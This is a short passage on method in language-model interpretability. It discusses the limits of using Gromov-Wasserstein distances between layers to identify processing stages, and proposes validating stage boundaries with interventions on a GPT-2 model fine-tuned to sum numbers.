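A language model also computes many things from the same text. For a restaurant review, these may include grammar, names, topic and sentiment, each processed in its own stages at its own depths. The GW distance between two layers combines the changes in all of these into one number. Researchers can separate them by using inputs that differ in only one respect, as in the multiple-choice questions for Gemma-2-2B, but they must decide in advance which variable to vary.

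Without an agreed list of variables, it is hard to show that any grouping is wrong. Gao and colleagues saw two or three groups in BERT and three or four in ResNet9, but had no known answer to check these counts against. A stricter test would be to predict what should happen at a proposed boundary, such as a particular variable becoming usable by later layers, and then check the prediction with interventions.

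Researchers can also put a known variable into a pretrained model by fine-tuning it on a synthetic task. The GPT-2 model that learned to sum three numbers is a good test case, because interchange interventions have shown that its partial sums emerge gradually between layers 4 and 11. If GW distances divided those layers into two sharply separated groups, the boundary would be an artifact of the method.
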